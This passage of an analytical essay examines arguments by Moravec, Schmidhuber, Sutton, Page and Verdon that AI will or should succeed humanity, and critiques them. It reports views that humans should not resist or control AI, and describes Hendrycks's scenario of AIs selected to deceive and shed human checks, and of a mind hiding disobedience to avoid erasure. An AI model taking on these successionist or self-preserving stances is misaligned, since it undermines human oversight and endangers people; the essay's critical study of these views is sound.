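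Schmidhuber's other reason for optimism is that he expects AIs to be curious about life. He held this view as recently as January 2025, when the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk published an interview with him, listed in getAbstract's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2025). In a Voicerank summary, apparently of the same interview, he dismisses fears of conflict between humans and AI and predicts that superintelligent AI scientists will be fascinated by their own origins and will want to protect life. He was more guarded in his earlier Scientific American essay, where he expected some AIs to remain fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it" and most to turn to other things. So AIs might stop protecting life once they understood it.

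Schmidhuber expects AI to serve people in the near term. In organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he says the near future will be strongly centred on humans, although they won't be able to follow AI in the long run. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he predicts that a data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth only $5 billion in ten years. He expects smaller, cheaper computers running open-source software to do the same work, so everyone will own powerful and transparent AI and a few big companies will not control it.

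This addresses the fear that a few companies will hold too much power, but not whether owners could correct or stop their AI systems. Cheap AI for everyone might even make a joint decision about succession harder, since one owner could release a system that sets its own goals after everyone else had agreed not to.

Truthdig counts both men among the "pro-extinctionists". The label fits Moravec, who expected biological humans to disappear and told them to bow out. It is less fair to Schmidhuber, who assumes in his comparison with ants that humans will still be around but will no longer matter much to the most powerful minds.

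### What makes someone an heir

Moravec's comparison holds only if the machines are our heirs in a sense that gives us reason to be glad when they take over. His writings suggest four things that might make them heirs in this sense: descent, likeness, upbringing and shared values.

Machines made by humans will certainly have a kind of descent from them, but that isn't enough to make the machines humanity's heirs. If a laboratory made a virus that killed everyone, nobody would call the virus humanity's heir. Descent isn't necessary either, because adopted children inherit from parents who did not produce them.

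Moravec's claim that the machines would be in "our image and likeness" is harder to assess, because one of his favourite designs looked nothing like a person. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) describes his "bush robot", whose metre-long stem branches repeatedly, ending in a trillion tiny fingers. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, the historian Michael Bess asks readers to imagine a few million of these robots living among us. He writes that they might be benign, indifferent or harmful, and stresses how profoundly they would differ from us.

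Moravec could say that the likeness is mental. According to Platt, he asked in high school what would happen if someone replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and at what point the person would stop being human. This thought experiment is a good reason to think that a mind need not consist of living cells, but it is persuasive because the same person seems to be there throughout. It therefore supports counting people who gradually become machines as still being us, but not robots that a company builds from scratch, since they do not start as people.

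In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec wrote that, depending on your point of view, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. But people who transform themselves give up much less than people who are replaced. Moravec used the phrase "worthy successor" long before the current debate over Faggella's concept of the same name.

The writer Kevin Kelly, on his site The Technium, defends the comparison by arguing that parents train children for "the inevitable letting go" and that it would be cruel to keep them under control for ever. Moravec likewise told Platt that robots would learn everything they know from us and would begin by imitating our goals. But parents usually give up control gradually, as a child shows that it can be trusted, so being raised by humans wouldn't be enough reason to release a machine from control.

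An AI could also learn from human culture without adopting any of its aims. A spy may know a country's language, songs and history better than most of its citizens and use that knowledge to bring the country down. An AI like this would carry human culture only as information, but it would still qualify as our successor under the evolutionary part of Moravec's argument, because our culture would survive in it and could keep evolving.

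But Moravec sometimes set a higher standard. The Futurist quotes him as saying that the machines can count as children of our minds because they will "share our goals and values" as well as learn our skills. The spy-like AI would not meet that standard. His evolutionary argument predicts which machines might take over, but those machines may not share our values, and only the part of his argument about shared values gives people a reason to be pleased about a takeover.

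Shared values are the most convincing of the four tests, provided the test does not require complete agreement. Children who reject their parents' religion and politics are still their heirs. A successor might drop many human customs and still care about knowledge, friendship and the suffering of others. If it cared about nothing that people care about, calling it our child would only describe where it came from.

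Moravec gave some reasons to expect decency to last. Exes would live a very long time and remember everyone they dealt with, so he thought trustworthy ones would find more partners than cheats would. Companies would probably keep much of the law that engineers had built into them, but he expected those laws to matter less as the companies redesigned themselves, and he expected Darwinian selection to decide which principles survived. Concern for reputation might not protect humans on Earth if they had nothing the Exes wanted to buy. An Ex could perhaps eat a few of them without losing any trading partners.

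### Displacement by force

Even genuine heirs normally have to wait until their parents die or choose to give the estate away. A son who kills his father to inherit sooner is a murderer, however many values they share, and the law in many countries bars him from inheriting.

Moravec told Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. But those adults die whether or not they have children, whereas humanity does not have to die out in the next century. In Moravec's story, it dies out because of the machines.

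He also argued that an asteroid, a disease or a change in the sun will sooner or later destroy us if we stay as we are. This is a reason to want descendants who can live elsewhere, but it doesn't justify their taking Earth from the people still living on it.

Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum considered Moravec's *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice called Moravec's concepts "horrific". Weizenbaum's comparison is unfair in one respect, because Moravec never urged anyone to kill people. He hoped people would live in comfort and have a painless end.

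The best reply open to Moravec is that the machines need not use force. He told Platt that he only wanted to give people a choice. They could buy a housecleaning robot or not, then a better one that learns, and later one that talks like a person and has their interests at heart. To extend his example, suppose that over several centuries more and more people choose to become machines, fewer have biological children, and the last human dies of old age, well cared for. Nobody would have been forced out, so the objection about force would not apply, and the change would be much like one generation giving way to the next.

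However, people who buy a robot to clean the house are not deciding who should run the future. Millions of sensible purchases could add up to a handover that no one had discussed and most buyers would have refused if asked. Such drift bypasses collective self-determination even though every buyer chose freely. Moravec did not seem to mind. When Platt asked about the rights of people who do not want this progress, Moravec answered that they would get used to it and that progress "is inflicted on people" just as natural evolution is.

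Moravec's own forecast also ends differently from the peaceful version. Some people choose to stay on Earth as humans, and machines that were never under their control later take the planet. To rely on the reply about choice, Moravec would have to consider that ending morally wrong and insist on preventing it. He did suggest that robot companies might defend Earth against threats from space, but he didn't expect humanity to last, and he thought the future belonged to the "wild" machines beyond our control.

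## Richard Sutton: succession as inevitable and not to be resisted

Richard Sutton shares Moravec's picture of machines as humanity's children, but he relies more on the argument that nobody has the power to stop AI from succeeding humanity. He encourages people to welcome this succession.

### Sutton's position since 2015

Sutton has defended succession for more than a decade. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes a 2015 talk in which he asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone, then asked whether it was so bad that humans are "not the final form of intelligent life". In slides for an early talk, available on the Future of Life Institute's website, he named sharing power as the hard problem in creating human-level AI. In the abstract for a 2016 lecture in Vancouver, he wrote that superintelligence was not imminent but might well arrive "within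 our lifetimes".

Sutton went further in 2023. According to Rifat, he told the Toronto conference that it was arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. He asked researchers to consider treating some systems more like citizens than tools. Then, in a talk called "AI Succession", he said that AI could "displace us from existence", which is Moravec's phrase, and that "we should not resist succession".

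Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised that talk in issue 340 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, and noted that Sutton did not claim the machines would kill anyone. Sutton expected that people could arrange a "comfortable retirement" for humanity if they managed the transition carefully. That is hard to reconcile with displacement from existence, unless the retirement is temporary. Sutton told Jacobin that biological extinction was "not the point", because human understanding and consciousness can go on "without meat humans".

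BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that, soon after winning the Turing Award in March 2025, Sutton called AI doomers "out of line" and their concerns overblown. He was disappointed that fellow researchers were, in his view, helping the public to demonise their field.

He is also trying to build what he forecasts. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes his MIT lecture about the architecture he believes can make superintelligence possible. Two months later he left Keen, programmer John Carmack's company, to start his own laboratory, Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

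### The four-step argument

Sutton explained why he considers succession inevitable in his September 2025 interview with Patel. His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, so superintelligence will follow.
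4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans", but his argument doesn't establish which. Someone who dreads rule by AI could therefore accept every step of it and spend their career trying to make sure that power goes to augmented humans.

Sutton's argument depends on the claim that humanity cannot act together on AI, which is stronger than the fact that nobody governs the whole world. People can act together on one matter while disagreeing about most others. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Both still signed the Montreal Protocol to restrict chemicals that destroy ozone, and neither had to accept the other's view of how to run the world to do so.

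AI would be harder to control by agreement than ozone-depleting chemicals were. The companies that made those chemicals could sell substitutes, whereas a country that secretly broke an AI agreement might gain a large military or commercial advantage. The number of parties able to break an agreement may also grow. In the newsletter that covered Sutton's talk, Clark reported that one start-up already had a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips, and he expected hundreds of clusters with thousands of chips each.

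Sutton's forecast also has no deadline, so only an agreement that lasted forever could prove it false, and no treaty's record justifies confidence in that. An agreement that lasted a century would only postpone succession, but it would give people a long time to learn how to build AI that treats them well. Coordination could therefore greatly change the outcome without refuting the forecast. The Toronto session, in which Sutton took part, left room for this possibility. Rifat lists among its points of agreement that history includes unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can have consequences even when technological progress looks inevitable.

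The prediction that researchers will work out how intelligence works is plausible if they have unlimited time. BetaKit reports that Sutton put the odds of something resembling artificial general intelligence at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. He does not think today's methods are enough. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says large language models, the systems behind chatbots, represent about a quarter of intelligence.

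Sutton's forecast might come true even if researchers never understand intelligence. Engineers already train systems whose inner workings they can only partly explain, and they might produce a superintelligence the same way. His forecast is more secure because it doesn't need the assumption that they will understand it. But the same possibility weakens his claim that AI is special because people understand it.

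The game of Go offers some evidence that progress wouldn't stop at the human level. Patel pointed out that AlphaGo was already superhuman and that its successor, AlphaZero, would beat it every time. Sutton replied that AlphaZero improved by learning from experience, without human knowledge. A system that learns this way has no obvious reason to stop improving when it reaches the level of its makers. But people would still have to choose to build such a system and keep running it, so the claim that they "won't stop" depends on whether they could agree to stop.

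The fourth and last step is that the more intelligent gain power. At the Toronto session, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, objected to thinking about intelligence in terms of dominance. He said that smarter beings have almost never exterminated less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said he wanted to develop approaches that avoid dominance. However, the more intelligent can gain power without exterminating anyone, which is all the fourth step requires. Humans, for example, decide how much forest the surviving chimpanzees may keep.

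A better objection starts from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", which Sutton told Patel he likes. If that is right, the ability to achieve goals has other parts, such as money, machinery, legal rights and other people's help. A brilliant prisoner may outthink every guard and still stay in the cell, because the guards have the keys. People could similarly limit what AI systems may own and operate.

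People would have to keep those limits in place even though every company and country could gain by relaxing them for its own AI, so the fourth step also depends on coordination. Sutton's forecast is fairly strong if people cannot coordinate, but if they can, whether it comes true depends on what they choose.

### Why an inevitable succession need not be good

Even if all four steps are correct, people would still have to decide how to feel about succession and what to do before it happens. Death is inevitable, but doctors still have good reason to postpone it and make it less painful.

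In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a big AI laboratory who, like Patel, shared Sutton's forecast without his enthusiasm. The employee expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, "which we cannot stop at this point". Teslo thought he sounded resigned. The employee preferred this future only to the one he feared most, in which everyone dies.

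Sutton's forecast is not enough to support his advice against resisting succession. If human action can't make a difference, resistance is wasted effort, but there is also little point in advising against it. If resistance can delay succession or change what kind of successor humanity gets, people need to know whether doing so would be worthwhile. Sutton told Patel that succession could have good, less good or bad outcomes, so he has to accept that human effort might help determine which of them occurs.

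The forecast is also partly about the behaviour of people who may hear it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises a story that makes technical advance "tantamount to an inevitable law of nature". Superintelligence will arrive only if many people work on it, and investors, officials and engineers have less reason to try to stop it if they believe that nobody can.

Sutton could reply that if he closed Oak Lab, others would continue the work. This is probably true, and it may excuse him for not stopping on his own. But others would also keep fishing an overfished sea if one fisherman stopped, and fishing communities have sometimes agreed on limits that no member would have adopted alone.

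### The age of design and the point of view of the universe

Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are separate from his forecast. He told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better, so discovering how intelligence works would be a great success for science and the humanities. Many people who fear AI could agree. But this discovery would not oblige anyone to give the resulting machines power, just as a biologist can celebrate understanding how a virus spreads without wanting to release it.

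Sutton then asked Patel to set aside being human and take "the point of view of the universe". From there, he sees four great stages: stars formed from dust, planets formed from stars, life arose on planets, and living things are now creating designed entities. Animals and plants are replicators, which can make copies of themselves, but parents do not understand how their children's minds work. He thinks people will understand the intelligence they design, so they can change it in new ways and at new speeds, and that AIs will in turn design other AIs.

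Sutton calls this new stage the age of design. He had already used the phrase for his first large public talk after the Turing Award. The talk appears in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). According to BetaKit, he said in the talk that creating intelligent machines that design new things is part of humanity's role in the universe.

Humanity may well be the first species on Earth to design other minds, and that would matter a great deal. But a later stage is not better because it comes later, just as Schmidhuber's complex galaxy is not better because it is complex. Astronomers expect the stars to burn out eventually, for example, and nobody needs to take pride in that. Sutton would also have to explain why the age of design requires humans to give up power.

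The contrast between design and replication is also less sharp than Sutton suggests. Engineers design the procedure by which an AI system learns, but not everything it comes to know or want. His preferred kind of AI would keep learning from its own experience after its makers had finished. They might understand the learning procedure perfectly and still be surprised by the result, as parents are by their children. Patel made a related point when he described the coming AIs as "entities we don't fully understand".

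Philosophers have used the idea of a universal point of view differently. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick used it to argue that one individual's good matters no more than another's. In this sense, it is an equally good reason not to ignore the interests of eight billion people and those of AIs, if AIs have any. A spectator who cares only about which species is the most advanced is not impartial, because he favours that species over the others.

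In the passage of Price's essay that Slashdot reproduces, Sutton says human extinction would be OK if humans really were "holding the universe back" from being the best universe it could be. It is hard to see how they could, since humans live on one planet and AIs could make almost everything else as splendid as they liked without removing anyone from Earth. If Sutton means this condition strictly, nearly every extinction that people worry about would fail to meet it.

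### Raising AI like a child

Sutton argues against controlling AI by comparing it with children. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, a Japanese version of an interview from 2025, he says that people guide and teach their children but do not treat them as machines to control. He adds that children who see compassion, fairness and cooperation adopt those values. He expects AI to learn in the same way and eventually become independent. He warns that people who treat AIs as adversaries may build systems that have every reason to resist.

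This argument is serious even for someone who cares only about human safety. A very capable mind with its own goals might learn to hide its disobedience if it knew its makers would erase it for disobeying. If the mind could also suffer, erasing it might be a terrible wrong. These dangers are reasons to treat such a mind decently and to avoid creating one until people know how to live with it.

Parents can manage without an off-switch partly because other safeguards exist. A toddler is weak, and an adult who attacks people faces neighbours, police and courts stronger than any one person. Sutton expects superintelligent AIs to become the most powerful beings, which would leave no such safeguards. Unlike a child, an AI could also make a million copies of itself before anyone noticed a problem.

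Patel used the same comparison to argue for shaping AI's values. He said parents should not plan their children's whole lives but are right to try to give them robust values, so that the children behave decently if they come to hold power. Sutton asked whether there were universal values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said parents can still teach children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests.

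Sutton's question is odd because he wants AIs to absorb compassion and fairness from the people around them. If those values are good enough to pass on by example, it isn't clear why passing them on deliberately would need universal agreement. He did call the idea of teaching general principles "all good" a little later, though he expected children to keep developing values that seem strange to their parents.

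### Fear and decentralised cooperation

Sutton also opposes control for political reasons. BetaKit reports that in his 2025 keynote he said calls for centralised control of AI are "eerily similar" to calls for centralised control of people, and that both come from fear. His examples for people were tariffs, economic sanctions and controls on speech. For AI, he mentioned letters asking for a pause, attempts to align AI with people's goals, limits on computing power, and general concern with safety. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals and still benefit each other.

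He made a similar argument when speaking to Patel, saying it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, because other people want it to go differently and conflict will follow. He would prefer people to work towards their own goals and look after their families, which they can control much better than the universe.

Central control of AI would have drawbacks. An authority that could stop anyone from building superintelligence would need to monitor a great many computers, and a bad government that took over this authority would be hard to remove. The issue of Clark's newsletter that describes Sutton's talk ends with a short story on this theme, set in 2032. A man secretly trains a medical AI in his basement to help his sick wife, which well-meant rules have made illegal, and the FBI arrives with a warrant.

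Some of Sutton's opponents share his dislike of concentrated power. In *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Yoshua Bengio fears that AI itself will concentrate power, so he argues for international regulation. The two men disagree partly about whether regulators or unregulated AI would be harder to restrain.

A policy motivated by fear can still be right. Building codes require fire escapes because people are reasonably afraid of burning to death. Sutton says that fear motivates the people who want limits on AI, but to show that those limits are a mistake, he has to show that the dangers are small or that the limits would make things worse.

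His comparison between AI and people also assumes that controlling an AI system can wrong it, as banning speech can wrong a person. The comparison is weaker if AI systems can't be wronged, because aligning them with human goals would then be more like steering a ship.

The most serious difficulty with decentralised cooperation comes from Sutton's own forecast that the most intelligent beings will gather resources and power. Traders cooperate when each has something the other wants and neither can simply take it. Where one side was much stronger, as in many colonial conquests, the weaker side often lost its land whatever it had to offer. Sutton's forecast therefore implies that the balance supporting cooperation will disappear. In his early slides, he named sharing power as the hard problem, and decentralised cooperation does not solve it. He also admitted in the keynote that humans often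 "suck" at cooperating, even though most of them are about equally powerful.

A treaty among independent countries is a form of decentralised cooperation. Governments with different goals could agree to limit AI because each would gain from the others' restraint, without giving any central authority power over them. Sutton's preference for cooperation over command therefore gives him no reason to oppose such a treaty. In his remarks about pauses and limits on computing power, he doesn't distinguish agreements that countries make freely from rules imposed on them.

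### Bad successors and unwilling losers

Patel challenges Sutton without disputing his forecast when he points out that the Nazis were human too. If even human descendants can be bad successors, deciding to see AIs as offspring doesn't settle how to feel about them. Patel's comparison doesn't show that AIs will be bad, but with it he shifts the discussion from what AIs are to what they will do.

Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the future anyway. They do not decide who controls nuclear weapons, and even as a citizen he often feels that nation states are out of control. Daniel Faggella's podcast The Trajectory titled its episode with Sutton "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Sutton added that people who like the present situation tend to be suspicious of change. He thinks the present situation is "pretty bad" and humanity's record is far from perfect,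 so he is open to change.

Neither answer deals with the possibility of a bad successor. A voter with almost no influence on a national election may still have excellent reasons to oppose a coup. A poor record is a reason to want improvement, but it doesn't show that a successor would be better. That requires evidence about the successor, and Sutton offered Patel very little.

Bengio was harsher when Jacobin asked him about the views of Sutton and Larry Page, saying that what they want is "playing dice with humanity's future". In the podcast, he argued that building machines that pursue their own goals instead of people's should be a crime, as human cloning is. The episode's outline connects this remark with Page in particular, so it would be unfair to present it as a call to prosecute Sutton for his opinions.

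Sutton grants that succession could turn out badly, but he advises people not to resist it. If they follow this advice, everyone bears the risk, including those who never agreed to take it, and in this respect the image of dice fits his position. Sutton can answer that succession will happen whatever people do, and that the chance of disaster is smaller than Bengio thinks. The first answer holds only if people cannot coordinate to prevent succession. The second is a factual dispute that better evidence about how advanced AI behaves could help settle.

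Sutton told Patel that a digital mind might send out copies of itself to learn new things and then absorb what they brought back. He warned that this knowledge could contain viruses or "hidden goals" that might change or even destroy the mind, and he expects this to become a major concern for AIs. People who give power to an AI whose goals they cannot inspect would be taking a similar risk.

Another dispute is over whether the less intelligent should accept losing, a question Sigal Samuel discussed with Sutton in Vox in May 2026. Sutton had raised much the same issue in a social media post. According to Slashdot's extracts from Price's essay, he asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter and is able to be. Price thought such views came down to "might makes right".

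Almost nobody accepts that greater intelligence gives a person the right to rule others. A chess champion may not take her neighbour's house, and people with severe intellectual disabilities have the same right to life as professors. If intelligence gives no such right among humans, Sutton needs to explain why it would give one to a machine.

Sutton could take a more modest position. He told Patel that people should avoid a feeling of entitlement, the thought that because "we are here first" things should always go well for them. Someone can agree that humans have no permanent claim to run the universe and still insist that they have a strong claim to their lives, their homes and some say in what happens to them. On this view, the less intelligent might accept losing first place but would be right to fight extermination.

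Sutton called it "a very important point" that people should not have change imposed on them, which points towards the modest position. But a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and he also says that succession is inevitable and that people should not resist it. He might mean that individuals should be free to decline implants or other enhancements, but those who declined would still live in a world that the successors ran.

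If Sutton means that humanity as a whole should be able to refuse, he accepts collective self-determination, at least in principle, and disagrees with many AI risk experts mainly about which choice to make and how dangerous it is. People would then need a way to refuse before the handover, which would require the kind of coordination he doubts they can achieve.

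## Larry Page and the effective accelerationists

Larry Page was Google's chief executive when it bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. Unlike Sutton, he has never set out his view of succession in writing. The public knows it mainly from other people's accounts of an argument he had with Elon Musk, so it should be treated as secondhand.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

The most useful eyewitness account is in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. He describes a party that Musk and his then wife gave in California's Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Late that night, Page and Musk argued about AI while a growing circle of guests listened. Page said that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free rather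 than trying to stop or enslave them. He also thought that life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form.

Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page worried that "AI paranoia" would delay the digital utopia and that armed forces would take over AI. Tegmark recalls that Page at times called Musk "specieist" for treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

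Tegmark was closer to Musk's side of the argument, and Musk had given Tegmark's institute $10 million that year. But Tegmark writes warmly of Page, and he published his account years before Musk and OpenAI went to court.

The New York Times later spoke to two people who had attended the party. Its report, *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), also places the quarrel in July 2015, with more than 30 guests present. In this version, Page predicted that humans would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed.

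Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, places the exchange at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, even in consciousness, since this would simply be the next stage of evolution. He calls Musk a "specist", and Musk answers, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." International Business Times' *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* follows the New York Times in dating the party to 2015.

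If Musk and Page quarrelled in 2013, it was before Google bought DeepMind, and the quarrel could help explain why Musk tried to stop the sale. If they quarrelled in 2015, it was a few weeks before the dinner that led to OpenAI. The 2015 date has better support, because Tegmark was there and names the day. There may also have been more than one quarrel, since Isaacson reports that Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house.

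The accounts also differ over what ended the friendship. Metz and colleagues report that Musk called the insult "the last straw" and that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. Fortune (2023) attributes the break to Musk's hiring of Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's top AI scientists, for OpenAI. The dispute over Sutskever may therefore have damaged the friendship as much as the disagreement about humanity's future.

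### What the 2026 trial added

Musk repeated the story in court on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. Musk dated the conversation to 2015 and told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", according to Roytburg (2026), *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* reports that he had never told the story under oath before.

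Musk's testimony went further than the earlier accounts by describing Page as accepting human extinction. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes Musk as saying that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk testified that Page answered this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". In Tegmark's account, Page expects freed digital minds to bring a good outcome, which is compatible with humans flourishing alongside them.

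Musk had reason to be careful under oath, but he was recalling a conversation from about eleven years earlier, and he had a stake in how the jury understood it. His case depended on OpenAI having begun as a charitable alternative to Google. In Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he goes straight from the insult to saying that the opposite of Google would be "an open-source nonprofit". OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that Musk wanted to keep AI away from anyone trying to make money on it, then acknowledged that his own AI company is for-profit.

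Courthouse News reported that Musk spoke in a monotone for much of his testimony and became most animated when he talked about Page. This suggests the memory matters to him, though people can feel strongly about conversations they misremember. The court had little reason to establish what Page believed. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026), the judge said this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

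It is therefore fairly certain that Page welcomed digital successors and accused Musk of speciesism. It is much less certain that he would have accepted human extinction, because that claim depends on the word of a former friend and business rival.

Even the better-supported version leaves a gap in Page's argument. In Isaacson's version, Page argues that a machine's consciousness would be just as valuable as a human's, which works only if the machine is conscious. But Tegmark recalls that at dinner that evening, Page called the question of whether machines would be conscious a red herring.

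Calling Musk a speciesist also leaves his main question unanswered. Someone who gave humans and digital minds equal weight would still want to know whether the digital minds would destroy everything else of value.

### Verdon's argument from thermodynamics

In Page's reported picture, intelligences compete and the best of them win. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google, has tried to ground a similar picture in physics. He helped to found effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos, and Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. His argument uses the idea of free energy, which is energy that can still do useful work, such as the energy in sunlight or fuel. It has four steps:

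1. Living things take in free energy, use it to maintain and copy themselves, and release heat. Physics favours arrangements of matter that do this well, so life arises and spreads.
2. More intelligent systems find and use free energy faster. A bacterium can use the sugar around it, while a civilisation can drill for oil and split atoms.
3. The universe therefore tends towards larger and more intelligent civilisations.
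4. People should side with this tendency by speeding up technology, markets and AI.

None of these steps gives humans a special role. Verdon and a co-author drew this conclusion in the principles they published in July 2022, writing that "e/acc has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". The substrate is the material a mind is made of. They also expected intelligence would have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars, which is close to what Tegmark reports Page saying.

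The first step draws on real physics but goes beyond it. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England derived a lower limit on the heat that a self-copying system must release. Suppose that the system copies itself at rate *g* and that copies fall apart at rate *δ*. If *Q* is the heat released in making a copy, *T* the temperature of the surroundings, *k* Boltzmann's constant, and *ΔS* the change in the system's internal entropy (its disorder, measured in units of *k*), then:

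*Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)*

The left side must be at least about 6.9 if copies form a thousand times faster than they fall apart, and at least about 13.8 if they form a million times faster. So a system that copies itself quickly and falls apart slowly must release heat or increase its internal entropy.

But the formula gives only the minimum heat a system must release to copy itself at a given rate. A system could release far more without copying itself any faster. The second law of thermodynamics implies that the total entropy of an isolated system will not fall, but not that matter will raise it as fast as possible. Some scientists have proposed that systems driven by a flow of energy tend to produce entropy as fast as they can, but this principle remains disputed.

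The second step has exceptions. A forest fire isn't intelligent, but it uses up free energy much faster than the animals in the forest do. Intelligence can also save energy, as when an engineer insulates a house. Verdon could correctly reply that humanity's total energy use has grown enormously as its knowledge has grown. But that growth reflects what people have wanted so far, and a wiser civilisation might want something else.

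Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth doesn't follow, because a tendency in nature isn't in itself a reason to help it along. Water tends to flow onto low ground, and the Dutch do nothing wrong by building dikes against it. Landymore makes a similar complaint about successionists in general, asking why their vision should be a cosmic imperative.

Taken literally, the fourth step also implies that people have a reason to burn every forest and leave every engine running, since using up free energy would be good in itself. Verdon wants civilisation and intelligence to grow but does not want any of this, so he must value them for some reason other than the heat they produce.

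He could argue openly that consciousness and knowledge are precious, and that civilisations that stop growing are more likely to collapse or lose out to others, so anyone who wants consciousness to last should want growth. This is a better argument because it starts from something many people value. But it has the same weakness as Schmidhuber's praise of complexity, because a machine economy could grow to use the energy of whole stars without any of its machines being conscious.

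### Accelerationists who want humans to benefit

Many people who want AI to advance quickly are not successionists. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is the best-known example. He expects AI to bring great abundance to people, and he has compared slowing it down to murder, arguing that it could save people who would otherwise die. In a 2023 essay, he described AI as code that people own and control, and wrote that it would not come to life any more than a toaster would.

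The two groups are easy to confuse because they are allies. In a manifesto later that year, Andreessen listed Beff Jezos among the patron saints of techno-optimism. But he also argued for supporting technology and markets because, he insisted, they serve people. Some e/acc writing takes a different view. One website promoting the movement expresses faith in a "technocapital singularity" and professes no affinity for biological humans.

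One way to tell the groups apart is to ask what they would do if they learned that the next AI system would spread intelligence across the galaxy but leave no humans alive. Someone who wants fast AI for human benefit would want to stop it, while a successionist who follows Verdon's principles to their conclusion would have no reason to object unless some alternative would spread intelligence better.

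Only the successionists reject human control as a value. In Haas's terms, Andreessen keeps something close to AI risk experts' principled belief in human control but rejects their causal beliefs and their policy enterprise. He doesn't think AI could escape from its owners, and he opposes the restrictions that many of these experts want. If he is wrong about the causes, his policies could still help bring about a handover he never wanted.

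### Whether competition would choose good successors

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, disputes the assumption that the winners of an evolutionary contest would be worth having. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection applies to AI as well as living things, because AI systems vary, developers copy and modify the successful ones, and some systems spread more than others.

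Hendrycks gives the example of a company that instructs its AI never to break the law and a less responsible company that instructs its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to do better. Companies that lose business will copy it or give their own systems more freedom. Hendrycks expects the most influential AIs to be selfish after many such rounds, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. The change could be fast, because many generations of AI could pass within one human generation.

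This is a direct problem for Page's reported view that the best would win. Competition selects whatever is best at surviving and spreading, and a system can do both well by deceiving people. The same objection applies to Verdon, since a system that captures a lot of energy may share none of its makers' values.

An accelerationist can answer that people choose which AI systems to copy, so the process is more like breeding dogs, which produced friendly animals from wolves, than like evolution in the wild. Hendrycks accepts that evolution can produce cooperation, as it has in ants, but argues that AI development is a poor setting for it. Competition gives companies reasons to remove human checks, and people then stop looking closely at the systems they are selecting. He presents his scenario as speculative and thinks that carefully designed motivations, constraints and institutions could counteract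 the pressure. His argument is therefore a reason to shape the competition before letting its outcome determine who runs the future.

A successionist who wants intelligence to fill the galaxy has a strong reason to be patient if shaping a successor takes time. Every year of delay wastes energy from the stars, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that this loss is tiny compared with what remains. If a good future would last a billion years and each year were equally valuable, a century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing that future by more than one in ten million.

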